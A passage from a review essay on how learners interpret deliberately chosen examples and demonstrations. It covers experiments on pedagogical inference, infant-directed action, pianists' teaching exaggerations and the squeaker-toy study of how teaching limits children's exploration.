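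The step from 4% to 13% requires only that learners believe the examples come from inside the concept, not that they have a teacher. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* makes a similar point about how people generalise from varied examples. Their conclusions depend on how they think the evidence was selected, but for that effect it isn't crucial whether they imagine a helpful teacher or a random draw from the category.

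Learners can make more mistakes if they wrongly assume they are being taught. If someone had picked two squares at random from this 3 by 3 rectangle, only 2 of the 36 possible pairs would be opposite corners. A learner who assumed that a teacher had marked opposite corners would therefore draw the wrong rectangle 94% of the time.

### Learners in the rectangle game

Shafto and colleagues had 73 undergraduates play the game. Eighteen of them taught first, and 87% of the points they marked as inside the rectangle fell in its corners, after allowing for area. These 18 then became learners, along with 26 students who had not taught. Both groups read that a teacher had chosen the points they saw. The remaining 29 had no teacher and chose two points themselves, clicking on each to find out whether it was inside the rectangle.

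When both points were inside, only the two groups with a supposed teacher drew rectangles with those points in the corners. When one point was inside and the other outside, only the students who had taught beforehand put the inside point in a corner. Those who had not taught tended to place it away from the corners, contrary to the model's prediction.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the students without a teacher had different points from the others as well as a different belief about them, and either could explain the difference. A computer, not the student teachers, also generated the "taught" points without using a true rectangle, so nobody could score the answers as right or wrong. Ouyang and Frank (2017) summarise the game in *Pedagogical learning* as showing that learners did better with helpful points, and worse when they believed that the same points were random, but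 Shafto and colleagues did not test that.

They came closer in an experiment with "widgets", cards that showed a horizontal line of varying length. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 widgets and chose three to teach somebody the range of lengths. Nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long one. Another 84 people then each saw three widgets, either a teacher's selection or a random draw, and rated how likely nine new lines were to be widgets. Half of these learners read that a teacher had selected the examples and half that they were random, regardless of where the examples actually came from. The gridworld studies used the same two-by-two design.

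Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the examples generalised less broadly. This makes sense because a teacher who wanted to convey the range would have included the extremes, so anything well beyond the examples is probably not a widget. The test statistic corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.7, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.2. The effect is much clearer than in either gridworld experiment, but it measures how far people's conclusions shifted, not whether they improved. People who saw random draws but believed that a teacher had picked them generalised most narrowly. Random draws tend to miss the extremes, so these learners were at risk of rejecting real widgets.

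### Reading meaning into a repeated choice

A third experiment by Shafto and colleagues gave every learner the same evidence. Eighty-six students learned how three variables, A, B and C, affected each other. In a chain, A switches on B, and B switches on C. In a common-cause structure, A switches on both B and C directly. The learner sees somebody switch on A twice, and all three come on both times, which fits either structure.

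A teacher trying to show a chain would have switched on A and then B, because B would turn on C but not A. A teacher trying to show a common cause has no pair of actions that would identify it conclusively, so repeating A is as good as any. The repetition therefore suggests a common cause, but only if a teacher chose it, because somebody still exploring might switch on A twice for no particular reason.

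Students who read that a teacher had chosen the actions leaned towards the common cause in ambiguous cases like this. They did so more than students who read that the person was still working out the structure, and the difference was clear among those who had first taught (p < 0.01) and borderline among those who had not (p = 0.054). In two further cases, where a variable unexpectedly failed to come on or came on without an obvious cause, only the students who had taught first drew the conclusions the model predicts.

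Across the rectangle and causal experiments, students who had taught first showed all seven effects that Shafto and colleagues looked for, and students who had only learned from a supposed teacher showed four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught can remember which examples they picked for which concept, so they don't have to work out a teacher's choices from scratch. This explanation needs a direct test, because the groups were small and counting significant results is a crude way to compare them. If it is right, it may help explain the weak effect in the gridworlds, where observers had not demonstrated anything themselves before watching.

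### Machines that assume a teacher

Researchers can program a computer to treat examples as chosen by a teacher, but they cannot be sure that people do the same. Ouyang and Frank first asked 39 people to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", by giving examples that did or did not match. Many paired a match with a near miss, such as 12345 and 1234. Other people then guessed the rules from these examples, but all received the same instructions, so the study does not compare people who were told they were being taught with people who were not.

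In the machine test, a literal and a pedagogical program each had to pick the right rule out of three candidates. In the most favourable setting, the literal program gave the right rule a probability of 0.25 and the pedagogical one 0.8. The literal program did worse than guessing because it gave shorter expressions higher probability, and for two of the four rules both wrong candidates were shorter than the right one. The pedagogical program also benefited from a model of a teacher that chose only among sets of examples real people had produced for these same candidates. With α = 1, which models a teacher who only mildly favours better examples, the pedagogical program's advantage disappeared.

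In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) had 30 people teach such programs live. Participants saw a pattern for strings of 0s and 1s and typed in examples to get the program to guess it. They did not know which of two "robots" assumed a teacher. When they could give only matching strings, they succeeded on 57 of 60 tasks with the pedagogical program and 29 of 60 with the literal one. (The abstract gives the literal program's success rate as 51%, but 29 of 60 is 48%.) When they could also give strings that did not match, they succeeded on 59 tasks with the pedagogical program and 58 with the literal one.

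Strings that match the target pattern can never rule out a broader one. If the target is "ends in 0", every example also fits "any string", and a literal program has no basis for preferring the narrower pattern. A pedagogical program can infer that somebody who meant "any string" would probably have included one that ended in 1. When people can also type a string that ends in 1 and mark it as wrong, a literal program can rule out "any string" without reasoning about their intentions. People still needed fewer examples with the pedagogical program. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings (2023)* extends the approach to 3,500 patterns, ten times as many, with a faster program that approximates pedagogical reasoning. People also succeeded more often and in fewer turns with this program than with a literal one.

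### How much people gain

Human learners have not shown gains on that scale. The two gridworld experiments, pooled and weighted by precision, give an odds ratio of about 1.09 for the message (95% interval 0.98 to 1.22). For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, that interval runs from no gain to about three percentage points. The same calculation from the showing coefficients gives a gain of 6 to 11 points for a better demonstration.

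A recent study with a different task also suggests that most of the benefit comes from the examples. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 295 people to play apprentices to a master craftsman. They had to work out three short patterns from a single ten-bead necklace that contained them. The necklaces came from human teachers, a model of a teacher or a random draw of valid necklaces, and the apprentices didn't know which. They recovered the most patterns from the human teachers' necklaces and the fewest from the random ones.

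But the apprentices did not seem to learn anything extra from the idea that a teacher had made the necklace. They recovered an average of 0.99 patterns out of three, while a simulated learner that assumed a random draw recovered 1.17. Inattention may have held them back, since in 30% of trials they named patterns that the necklace could not contain. Every apprentice also had the same cover story, so the study does not show how they would have done without it.

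For adults, then, knowing about the teacher matters most when the examples fit several answers and a teacher with a different answer in mind would have chosen different examples. The widget and repeated-switch tasks met both conditions, and people's conclusions shifted in the direction the theory predicts. In the jumper game, the landings alone settled most of the question, and announcing the teacher's intention had no measurable additional effect.

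## Exaggerated movement: parents with infants, experts with pupils

The adults who taught in the grid games were told to show and were playing for money. Parents also change how they move when they show a toy to a baby, even though they aren't paid for a clear lesson and the baby can't read a message saying that someone is trying to teach it. Psychologists call this infant-directed action, or "motionese", by analogy with "motherese", the high, sing-song speech adults use with babies.

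### Eight features on film

Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn described this exaggerated movement in 2002 after filming 51 mothers with five unfamiliar objects. Some mothers showed the objects to their own infant, aged 6 to 8 or 11 to 13 months, and the rest showed them to an adult they knew well, such as a husband or close friend. Every mother had a note listing two things each object could do, which kept the actions comparable.

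Coders then rated the films on eight features, listed in Przednowek's *Uncovering the Scope of Infant-Directed Action* (2009). They rated how expansive and how fast the mother's movements were, how often she repeated them, and how close to her partner she held the object. They also rated "punctuation", which was whether her movements were sharp with many pauses or gentle and continuous. The other three features were how simple the demonstration was (single actions separated by pauses, or a complicated series), how enthusiastic she seemed, and how interactive she was, which covered eye contact, offering the object and handling it together.

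Mothers scored higher with infants than with adults on range of motion, repetition, closeness, simplicity, enthusiasm and interactiveness. Brand and colleagues had also expected slower and more punctuated movement, but found no difference in either. The ratings did not differ between the younger and older infants.

Przednowek repeated the study with 21 mothers and 21 fathers, who each showed objects to their own baby and to an adult. The mothers showed all of the original six changes except simplicity. Like the mothers, the fathers came closer and interacted more. They also changed their speed, but showed no detectable change in the other features. A direct comparison of the two groups turned up few differences, so these results don't show that fathers exaggerate less. With 21 people, a study like this would miss a true change of d = 0.5 about four times in ten.

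Ratings can also be biased, because a coder who finds a mother enthusiastic may see her movements as larger than they are. A single score for a whole session can hide opposite changes in different actions.

### Four toys and a set of motion cameras

Van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Motion tracking of parents' infant- versus adult-directed actions reveals general and action-specific modulations*, used cameras to track a marker on each of the parent's index fingers instead of relying on coders' impressions. They built four cylinders that looked the same except for colour. One rattled when shaken, one made a noise when twisted, one lit up when pressed and one came apart when pulled. Forty parents, 37 of them mothers, showed all four to their own 14-month-old and to two adults. To keep parents from thinking about their own hands, the researchers told them the study was about how infants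 and adults learn.

One of the adults was the experimenter, who plainly knew the toys, and the other was an actor who pretended never to have seen them. Including the actor tested whether parents exaggerate for anyone who doesn't know how a toy works. Parents' movements didn't differ detectably between the two adults on any measure, but they did differ between the infant and either adult. However, an adult needs only one look to learn to press a cylinder, and van Schaik and colleagues suggest that adult novices might get the same treatment as infants if the action were as hard as a sports technique.

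Parents held every toy closer to the infant, showed its effect for longer and repeated the demonstration more often. Every parent demonstrated to all three partners, so d here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.9 means that about 82% of parents changed in the same direction. For closeness, d was above 1.3 with every toy, and for the duration of the effect it was above 0.7 with three of the toys. Parents kept the light on longer for infants than for the experimenter (d about 0.5), but not detectably longer than for the supposed novice.

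The size and speed of the movement depended on the action:

| Action | Size of movement for infants | Speed for infants | Average number of demonstrations: infant / adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake to rattle | Larger (d about 0.6) | Slower (0.7 to 0.9) | 2.2 / 1.0 |
| Twist to make a noise | No clear change | Slower (0.9 to 1.0) | 4.1 / 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Press to light up | Larger than for the experimenter only (0.6) | Faster than for the experimenter only (0.5) | 5.6 / 1.3 to 1.4 |
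| Pull apart | No clear change | No clear change | 1.8 / 1.0 to 1.1 |

Van Schaik and colleagues think that parents slow down when the infant has to reproduce the movement itself. The infant must twist the cylinder the right way to make it produce a noise. But the path a finger takes to a button doesn't affect the light, so parents can make that movement large and quick to catch the infant's eye. This would also explain why earlier studies, which averaged over different kinds of action, disagreed about speed.

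Four toys are too few to settle the point. The two that parents moved slowly were also the two that made a sound, so either property could be responsible. The speeds are also not quite comparable. Van Schaik and colleagues counted pauses of up to a second as part of the action for the noisy toys, but timed only the movement that led to the effect for the others, so some of the apparent slowing may be due to pauses.

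### What the infants learned

Parents could pass each toy back and forth as often as they liked, so van Schaik and colleagues could compare the demonstrations just before an infant's success with those just before a failure. The movements did not differ in size or speed between the two.

Unexpectedly, infants did better when their parents stayed a little further back, even though parents came closer for infants than for adults. The parent's hands were on average about 29 cm from the infant's edge of the table before a success and about 24 cm before a failure. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that there may be a "just right" distance, because an infant can't see the whole of a large movement right in front of its face. Parents who held the rattle further away did shake it more widely (r = −0.42 between closeness and distance covered).

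Alternatively, parents may lean in when a baby is struggling or losing interest, in which case the failures would lead to the closeness. This fits less well with the finding that parents who had rated their baby's motor skills highly also came closer. Parents weren't assigned to distances at random, so the recordings can't show which explanation is right. The only other difference was that the twisting toy's noise lasted an average of 4.5 seconds before a success and 2.9 seconds before a failure. Infants succeeded in only about a tenth of their attempts with that toy, so this result rests on very few successes.

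Schreiner, van Schaik and colleagues (*Let's talk action*, 2020) reanalysed recordings of 35 of the mothers and combined the four measures of movement into one score. Mothers with high scores made wider, faster movements, showed the effects for longer and stayed further from the infant. The score accounted for 12% of the variation in infants' success, a correlation of about 0.35 with a 95% interval from just above zero to about 0.6. The pitch of the mothers' speech accounted for another 16%, and infants whose mothers used a wider range of pitch did better. Both results only just reached significance (p = 0.042 and 0.049).

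The finding about speech is awkward for anyone who thinks that infant-directed action works by carrying information. A rising and falling voice tells a baby nothing about how to twist a cylinder, and these mothers spoke and demonstrated at the same moment only 6% of the time. If the voice helped, it probably did so by keeping the baby interested. (Alternatively, lively babies may both learn faster and draw livelier speech from their mothers.)

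### Repetition that follows the task

What mothers repeat is better evidence that the changes carry information. In *Repetition in infant-directed action depends on the goal structure of the object*, Brand, McGee and colleagues (2009) had 39 mothers show their infants six objects. Three had steps that depended on each other, as when someone has to take the lid off a box before reaching the toy inside, and three had unrelated actions that could come in any order. Mothers were more likely to repeat the whole series when the steps depended on each other, and more likely to repeat single actions when they didn't.

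An infant could learn from this pattern just by tracking which actions tend to follow which. Suppose a mother lifts the lid and then takes out the toy, three times in a row. Taking out the toy follows lifting the lid every time. If she instead rolls a ball three times and then squeezes it three times, a squeeze follows only one of the three rolls. Both demonstrations contain six actions, but only the first suggests that the two kinds of action belong together.

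A wish to entertain would not explain why the mothers matched their repetition to the structure of the task, but the object itself might. To take the toy out again, a mother has to put it back, and she may well close the lid too. All 39 mothers were demonstrating to infants, so the study shows that the repetition is informative, but not that they would have repeated things differently for an adult. Brand and colleagues also leave open whether the mothers meant the repetition to teach.

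Exaggerated movement may not require an intention to teach. In *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring*, long-tailed macaques that flossed their teeth with hair paused more often, repeated the action more and flossed in longer bouts when their infant was near. They spent about the same total time with the hair whether or not the infant was there. Establishing that a macaque reasons about what its infant believes would take much more evidence.

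### Attention and information

A simpler rival account is that babies like large, lively, repeated movement, so they watch for longer and therefore learn more. On this view, a parent's exaggerations need not convey any specific information about the task.

Infants prefer to watch infant-directed action. Brand and Shallcross (2008) showed babies two films side by side, one of a mother demonstrating to an infant and one of a mother demonstrating to an adult. Both 6- to 8-month-olds and 11- to 13-month-olds looked longer at the infant-directed film, even when the mothers' faces were blurred. Koterba and Iverson (2009) tested which features hold attention by telling caregivers of 8- to 10-month-olds to make large or small movements and to repeat them or not. Infants looked longer when the movements were large, repeated or both than when they were small and not repeated. Repetition also changed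 how the infants explored the toys afterwards.

Larger movements may attract attention only because they are unusual. Meyer, van Schaik and colleagues tested this in *How infant-directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration* (2022), using films of an animated figure stacking rings, building a tower of cups and dropping balls into a bucket. Each infant saw one activity with normal movements, one with large movements and one with an unpredictable mixture of the two. Electrodes on the scalp measured theta power, the strength of a slow brain rhythm that earlier research had linked to attention when recorded over the front of the head. The researchers tested 47 infants of about 15 months and could use the data from 23.

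Theta power was highest for the mixture (d of about 0.5 compared with normal movements and 0.6 compared with large ones). Large movements alone produced no more theta power than normal ones. The effect was clear at only one of the three electrodes that Meyer and colleagues had chosen in advance.

They then calculated how surprising each movement would be to an observer who kept count of the previous ones. Surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the observer would have given the movement beforehand. After two large and two normal movements, the observer puts the chance of another large one at 1/2, so a large movement carries 1 bit of surprise. After four large movements in a row, the observer puts the chance of a fifth at 5/6, so a fifth carries 0.26 bits. Surprise predicted theta power slightly better than the complexity of the sequence did (AIC scores of 2380 and 2383, where lower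 is better).

The link from attention to learning is weaker. Infants with more theta power during the mixed movements were more likely to perform that action later, with a correlation of about 0.5 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. But infants who pay close attention may be better learners in general. When given only the right objects, 12 of 22 infants performed the action they had seen with mixed movements, 12 the one with large movements and 9 the one with normal movements. The mixed movements held attention better than the large ones but led to no more successes, so these counts give the attention account little support.

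Some experimental evidence suggests that infant-directed action helps children learn. In a 2014 study by Williamson and Brand, two-year-olds imitated more after an infant-directed demonstration than after an adult-directed one. The experimenter changed several features at once, including size, repetition, closeness and emotional warmth, so the result doesn't show which helped. Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning*, cite a 2022 study in which even 4-month-olds more easily registered which object they had seen when an adult presented it in this style. They conclude from such studies that infants benefit.

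If children who watch equally closely learn different amounts, attention cannot fully explain the difference. In *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children?*, Shneidman, Todd and Woodward (2014) gave 32 children aged 18 months six toys to try before and after a demonstration. The demonstrator used each toy in an odd way, such as opening a box with her chin. For half of the children, she and a second adult talked to the child. For the other half, they talked only to each other, in the same sing-song voice. The children they talked to gained more from the demonstration, with a d of about 0.8 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.5.

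The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they watched (d ≈ 0.5, p = 0.15), but with 16 children in each group, the difference could still be real. The adults also changed whom they were speaking to, not how they moved. The experiment therefore counts against attention as a complete explanation of learning from adults, but it does not isolate the effect of exaggeration.

The two accounts overlap, since a movement that draws the eye to the right place at the right moment is already informative. Nagai and Rohlfing (2009), in *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning*, applied a computer model of attention to films of parents demonstrating to infants and to adults. The model responds only to visual features such as colour and motion and has no information about the task, yet it can pick out parts of a scene that are likely to be important. A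 baby could benefit in the same way without working out why the parent paused. A pure attention account can't easily explain why the changes should differ from one action to another, as they did in van Schaik and colleagues' recordings. Studies of expert musicians test this point more directly.

### Pianists who exaggerate one thing

Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022), in *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, asked skilled pianists to play a short exercise as if to an audience and as if to students who knew the notes but were learning the expression. One version of the score alternated between legato (smoothly joined notes) and staccato (short, separate ones), and another alternated between loud and soft. The first experiment used recordings of 31 pianists on a digital piano that logged the timing and force of every key press.

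Pianists left a longer gap between staccato notes when teaching than when performing, 134 milliseconds on average compared with 128 (d about 0.27, relative to the variation between pianists). They joined legato notes much as they did in performance. When teaching loud and soft, they made a bigger jump in volume where the music changed from one to the other, by 16% from soft to loud and by 21% from loud to soft (d about 0.4 for both), but they did not play the loud passages detectably louder or the soft ones detectably softer overall. Tominaga and colleagues found the bigger jumps in an exploratory analysis, and report consistent results from a second experiment with a more natural piece of music.

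The pianists did not change the smoothness of their playing when they were teaching loudness. They slowed down by about 2% when teaching articulation, but not when teaching loudness. If they had exaggerated only to sound interesting, they would presumably have exaggerated everything a little. However, when they taught articulation, the difference in loudness between staccato and legato notes also shifted slightly (p = 0.011), although neither kind of note changed detectably by itself.

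These changes are small. The pianists had no pupil in the room, a metronome had just given them the tempo, and only 10 of the 31 had ever taught. Tominaga and colleagues did not test whether a beginner would notice or learn from an extra 5 or 6 milliseconds of silence.

### The effect of being watched

The pianists imagined listeners in both conditions, and the parents always had somebody across the table. This is an important strength of both studies, because people move differently in front of others even when they aren't teaching.

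Zimmermann, Schiano Lomoriello and Konvalinka (2022), in *Intra-individual behavioural and neural signatures of audience effects and interactions*, showed this with the mirror game, an exercise based on theatre improvisation. Two people sat facing each other, each with a slider that moved about 20 cm from side to side, and had to make interesting movements for 25 seconds at a time. A wall hid their faces and bodies, but a panel in it could turn clear to show the other person's hand. Each of the 42 participants moved alone with the panel opaque, moved while the partner sat still and watched, and moved in time with the partner.

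People made their largest movements when a partner was watching. They also moved more slowly and less variably than when they were alone, much as they did when they were trying to stay together. Nobody had asked them to teach, and there was nothing to learn. Many people would expect a teacher to make larger, slower movements too, so a study that compares teaching while watched with acting alone could find this pattern and attribute it to teaching when it was an effect of being watched.

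In Ho and colleagues' grid games, too, only the showing group had an audience. But a marker that moves one tile at a time can't make larger or smoother movements, and an audience gives players no obvious reason to visit every safe colour or to jump over a red tile. An audience could explain the looping, because players who know that someone is watching might loop just to put on a show. The safest comparison is between two audiences that differ only in what they need to learn.

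Sacheli and colleagues describe a study that comes close to this. Adults had to show a partner where a goal was on a virtual game board, using only their movements. Some believed that the partner was a child, but the partner was always another adult. The adults changed the timing of their movements more when they believed they were playing with a child. They can't have been reacting to anything childlike in the partner's play, so their belief about who was learning must have made the difference.

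### Undoing a teacher's exaggeration

Slowing an action down to teach it also misrepresents it. A tennis coach who serves in slow motion does not want her pupil to serve that slowly in a match. The pupil can leave out irrelevant actions, such as the coach adjusting her hat, but every serve has a speed, so he has to replace the slow speed with a faster one.

*Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission episodes* (Strachan, Curioni and colleagues, 2021) uses this problem to separate two theories of how people learn from each other. Learners may copy what they saw, apart from random errors, or they may reconstruct it by working out what the teacher was trying to get across and reproducing that. This resembles the difference between a literal and a pedagogical learner.

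Suppose a musician normally leaves 300 milliseconds between notes but slows to 400 for a lesson. A learner who copies the lesson will play at around 400, while one who reconstructs the normal performance will play at around 300. Now suppose the teacher also stretches one gap to 600 milliseconds to mark the start of a new phrase. A learner might correct the overall speed but mistake the long gap for part of the tune. Playing everything in three quarters of the time would give gaps of 300 and 450 milliseconds, so the rhythm would still be wrong even though the tempo was right.

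For this reason, Strachan and colleagues measured tempo and rhythm separately. Participants had to learn the notes of a short melody before continuing. They watched the musician practise it without any special instructions, then saw him play it either as a lesson or as a performance for an audience, and they knew which they were watching. Strachan and colleagues conclude that this method can distinguish copying from reconstruction, which is difficult in ordinary studies because a faithful copy and a good reconstruction often look the same.

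Unlike most learners, the participants had seen the normal version, so they could correct towards it, and they knew why the second version was different. Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that a lesson may favour reconstruction even without these advantages, since a pupil can easily guess that a slow teacher expects faster playing. They included the performance partly because a stylish pause gives no similar hint about how the pupil should play.

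People don't always make the correction. *Moving higher and higher*, a 2017 study, found that imitators were influenced by the path of a movement they had watched even when there was no sensible reason for that path. So if a teacher lifts a hand too high for emphasis, pupils may lift theirs too high as well. In many of the cases above, this would do little harm. A baby who copies an oversized shake still hears the rattle, and a pupil who copies the pianists' staccato will leave a gap a few milliseconds too long. The danger is greater when the action depends on the exaggerated feature, as a tennis serve depends on speed.

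### Predictability and surprise

Research on how adults coordinate with each other has developed separately from research on parents and infants, and Sacheli and colleagues try to join the two. When two people carry a heavy box, one of them may slow down more than necessary to warn the other that it is time to put it down. Psychologists call this signalling. Like a parent's demonstration, it makes the movement less efficient in order to tell somebody something, and people tend to drop it once the partner no longer needs it. (People also exaggerate when the learner is a robot.)

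Sacheli and colleagues propose that adults make their movements more or less predictable depending on the purpose. A partner who has to act at the same moment needs to predict the movement, while a baby who is learning what a toy does may benefit more from an unexpected movement that draws attention to the important part. The results from the mirror game and from Meyer and colleagues' films fit this proposal, since people moved less variably when they were coordinating, and infants paid more attention to a varied demonstration.

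Parents also seem to adjust how much they vary their movements in response to what the baby does. In a 2015 study by Fukuyama and colleagues, mothers showed 11- to 13-month-olds how to put cups inside each other. The mothers' movements became more varied after the baby had done something irrelevant with the cups, and less varied after the baby had done it correctly. A fixed habit of exaggerating around babies would not produce this pattern, but trying to win back a distracted baby's attention might.

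The proposal also suggests how to separate the effect of teaching from the effect of an audience. If being watched makes people's movements more regular and teaching infants makes them less regular, variability should distinguish the two even where size and speed can't. Nobody has run that comparison on the same people. Sacheli and colleagues also found no study of how adults change their movements to coordinate with an infant, as opposed to teaching one, so half of their contrast is untested at the age that interests them most. (Their review also reverses one of van Schaik and colleagues' findings, stating that parents sped up to shake the rattle and slowed down for the light.) A direct test could film the same parents, with the same cameras, handing a toy to their baby and showing the baby how it works. Sacheli and colleagues' account implies that the parents would move more predictably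 when handing over the toy.

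## What children conclude when an adult teaches on purpose

A parent who makes eye contact with a baby and says "look" before shaking a rattle changes the demonstration, even if the movement stays the same. Psychologists call these signals ostensive cues. Eye contact, the child's name and phrases such as "watch this" all show that an action is meant for the observer.

The theory of natural pedagogy, which Gergely and Csibra developed in the 2000s, gives these cues a central role in how children learn. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) summarises the theory as the claim that human communication is specialised for passing on knowledge that learners can't easily work out by watching, such as what a tool is for. *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization* (Butler and Tomasello, 2016) says the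 theory holds that infants are born able to recognise the cues, that they expect the cues to refer to something, and that they expect what follows to be true of a whole kind of thing, not just of one object on one occasion.

An infant who sees somebody grimace at a toy could conclude that this person dislikes it. If the person first catches the infant's eye, the theory predicts a broader conclusion, that the toy is unpleasant and other people will dislike it too. Butler and Markman (2010), in *Pedagogical Cues Influence Children's Inductive Inference and Exploratory Play*, cite studies in which 14-month-olds seemed to reason this way. (Some of the infant studies of gaze and memory behind the theory have since failed to repeat.)

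On another view, the child is a pedagogical learner, who uses the cues as evidence of what the adult is trying to do and then asks why someone with that aim would choose this action. Butler and Tomasello say both views could be right, because infants might start with a simple bias and refine it as they learn to reason about other people. The views make different predictions when an adult gives the cues but doesn't finish the lesson, or teaches without addressing the child.

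### Turning on a light with the head

In a 2013 experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely, 14-month-olds watched an adult bend down and switch on a light with her forehead. For some infants, her hands were free on the table, while for others she held a blanket around herself with both hands. She either called the infant's name and made eye contact first, or never interacted with the infant and waited for a second experimenter to signal that the infant was watching.

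When an adult addressed infants first, they copied her head movement more often if her hands had been free than if they had been occupied. When she did not address them, whether her hands were free made no detectable difference. Neither factor had a significant effect overall, but their interaction did. Ho and colleagues used these results to test their models of literal and pedagogical learners.

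If an adult turns on a light with her head when her hands are free, a literal learner might think she is acting oddly, while a pedagogical learner can infer that she wants to show that using the head matters. If her hands are occupied, she has to use her head, so the pedagogical learner concludes only that the light is worth turning on, and can use a hand to do it. Closer attention alone would not explain why the cues' effect would depend on whether the adult's hands were free.

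Ho and colleagues apply the same models to a 2015 study by Hernik and Csibra, in which infants watched films of a person placing bananas under upturned flower pots. Unpeeled bananas came out from under a blue pot peeled, and peeled bananas came out from under a pink pot unpeeled. Infants later looked longer when a pot seemed to have produced the wrong result. Those the person had addressed during the original films did so in both rounds of testing, while the others did so only in the first. Being addressed seems to have made the infants' conclusions harder to overturn, although even infants who had not been addressed learned something about the pots.

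### A toy with four functions

The best-known experiment with older children, *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011), tested a less welcome effect of teaching. The researchers built a toy out of coloured pipes with four functions that were hard to spot: one tube squeaked when pulled out of another, a hidden button turned on a light, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes contained mirrors. They tested 85 children aged four to six at a science museum, with 25 in the taught group and 20 in each of three other groups.

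In the taught group, the experimenter said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works," and made it squeak twice. In the interrupted group, she gave the same lesson, then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In the accident group, she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident and then did it again. The last group saw no demonstration. The experimenter encouraged every child to work out how the toy worked, then left them to play for as long as they liked.

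| Group | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Share of play on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 s | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 s | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 133 s | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.2 | not applicable | 1.15 |

The taught children tried fewer kinds of action and found fewer of the other functions, even though they had received the same encouragement to explore. They tried fewer kinds of action even in the first minute, so their shorter playing time doesn't explain the whole difference. The gap in kinds of action between the taught group and the average of the other three groups was about 0.7 in d, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 1.2.

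Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the taught children drew a reasonable conclusion. Suppose a child thinks the toy is as likely to squeak and light up as to only squeak. Pulling the tube by accident produces a squeak in either case, so seeing this happen leaves the child 50% confident that the toy only squeaks. A helpful teacher who knew about the light would normally show it. If she would leave it out one time in ten, a lesson about the squeak alone multiplies the odds that the toy only squeaks by ten, which raises the child's confidence to 91%.

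This conclusion requires a teacher who knows the toy, wants to help and has had time to finish. Bonawitz and colleagues expected an interrupted lesson to have no such effect, because the teacher might have been about to show something else. It could still give the child a little information. If a teacher who knew about both functions was equally likely to start with either, seeing the squeak first would double the odds that the toy only squeaks, raising the child's belief from 50% to 67%. The share of play on the squeaker was highest in the taught group, lower in the interrupted group and lowest in the accident group, but the groups are too small to establish a gradual effect.

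The interrupted group is the fairest comparison because those children heard the same words and saw the same demonstration as the taught group. Bonawitz and colleagues' main test instead compared the taught group with the average of the other groups, and a significant result there doesn't show that the other groups were alike. Their published averages and test statistics imply p-values of about 0.04 to 0.08 for the taught group against the interrupted group alone, depending on the measure. On its own, the original experiment is therefore only weak evidence that these two groups differed.

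### Overhearing a lesson

If children reason about why a teacher chose a demonstration, they should sometimes learn from lessons meant for other people. Bonawitz and colleagues tested this with another 64 children, 16 in each group. The experimenter gave the squeaker lesson to the child, to the child's parent, or to another child about two metres away. In the fourth group, she walked the same distance away, said she liked to make the toy squeak, and made it squeak without addressing anybody.

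Children tried an average of 3.1 kinds of action after being taught directly and 3.9 after overhearing another child being taught. They tried 5.3 after overhearing their parent being taught and 5.1 after watching the experimenter act for her own enjoyment. A teacher chooses what to show based on what the pupil doesn't know. Another child probably knows about as much as the observer does, so a function the teacher doesn't show that child probably doesn't exist. But she might leave a function out when teaching a parent because the parent already knows about it or wouldn't be interested.

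Children may have paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule this out, but they report that children in the two groups were equally likely to learn the squeak.

Bonawitz and colleagues conclude from both experiments that ostensive cues are neither sufficient nor necessary for children to treat a demonstration as teaching. Children whose lesson was interrupted explored more than the taught group, even though the experimenter had addressed them directly. When she taught another child instead, the children who overheard the lesson still restricted their play. But she gave the other child plenty of cues, so the experiment doesn't show that children would recognise a lesson without any. Bonawitz and colleagues also note that natural pedagogy is mainly a theory about infants, and that preschoolers may have learned to look beyond the cues.

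### When a teacher leaves something out

Taught children might stay with the squeaker without concluding anything about the toy's other functions. They could think the teacher has shown them the most enjoyable way to play, or the only permitted one. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* that either belief would lead children to explore less.

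Studies led by Gweon in 2014 and 2015 suggest that children from about the age of four draw conclusions about a toy from the way an adult demonstrates it. Children who knew what a toy could do watched a teacher demonstrate one function. They rated the teacher lower if the toy had four functions than if it had only one. When the same teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy, children who had seen an incomplete lesson explored the toy more widely than those who had seen a complete one.

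A child who took the demonstration only as a rule about how to play would have little reason to criticise the teacher for leaving out the other functions. The wider exploration also fits the calculation above. If the child learns that this teacher leaves out a second function half the time instead of one time in ten, a lesson about one function raises the child's confidence that there are no others to 67% instead of 91%.

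Including a step in a demonstration suggests that it is necessary, just as leaving out a function suggests that it doesn't exist. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues tested this in 2011 by showing preschoolers several sequences of actions on a toy, some of which produced an effect. Suppose the toy works after somebody knocks, stretches and pulls it, and again after they squash, stretch and pull it. The first step is probably irrelevant, since the toy works with either version, and a child who learns only from results could try just stretching and pulling. But somebody who already knew how the toy worked would have had little reason to include a useless step.

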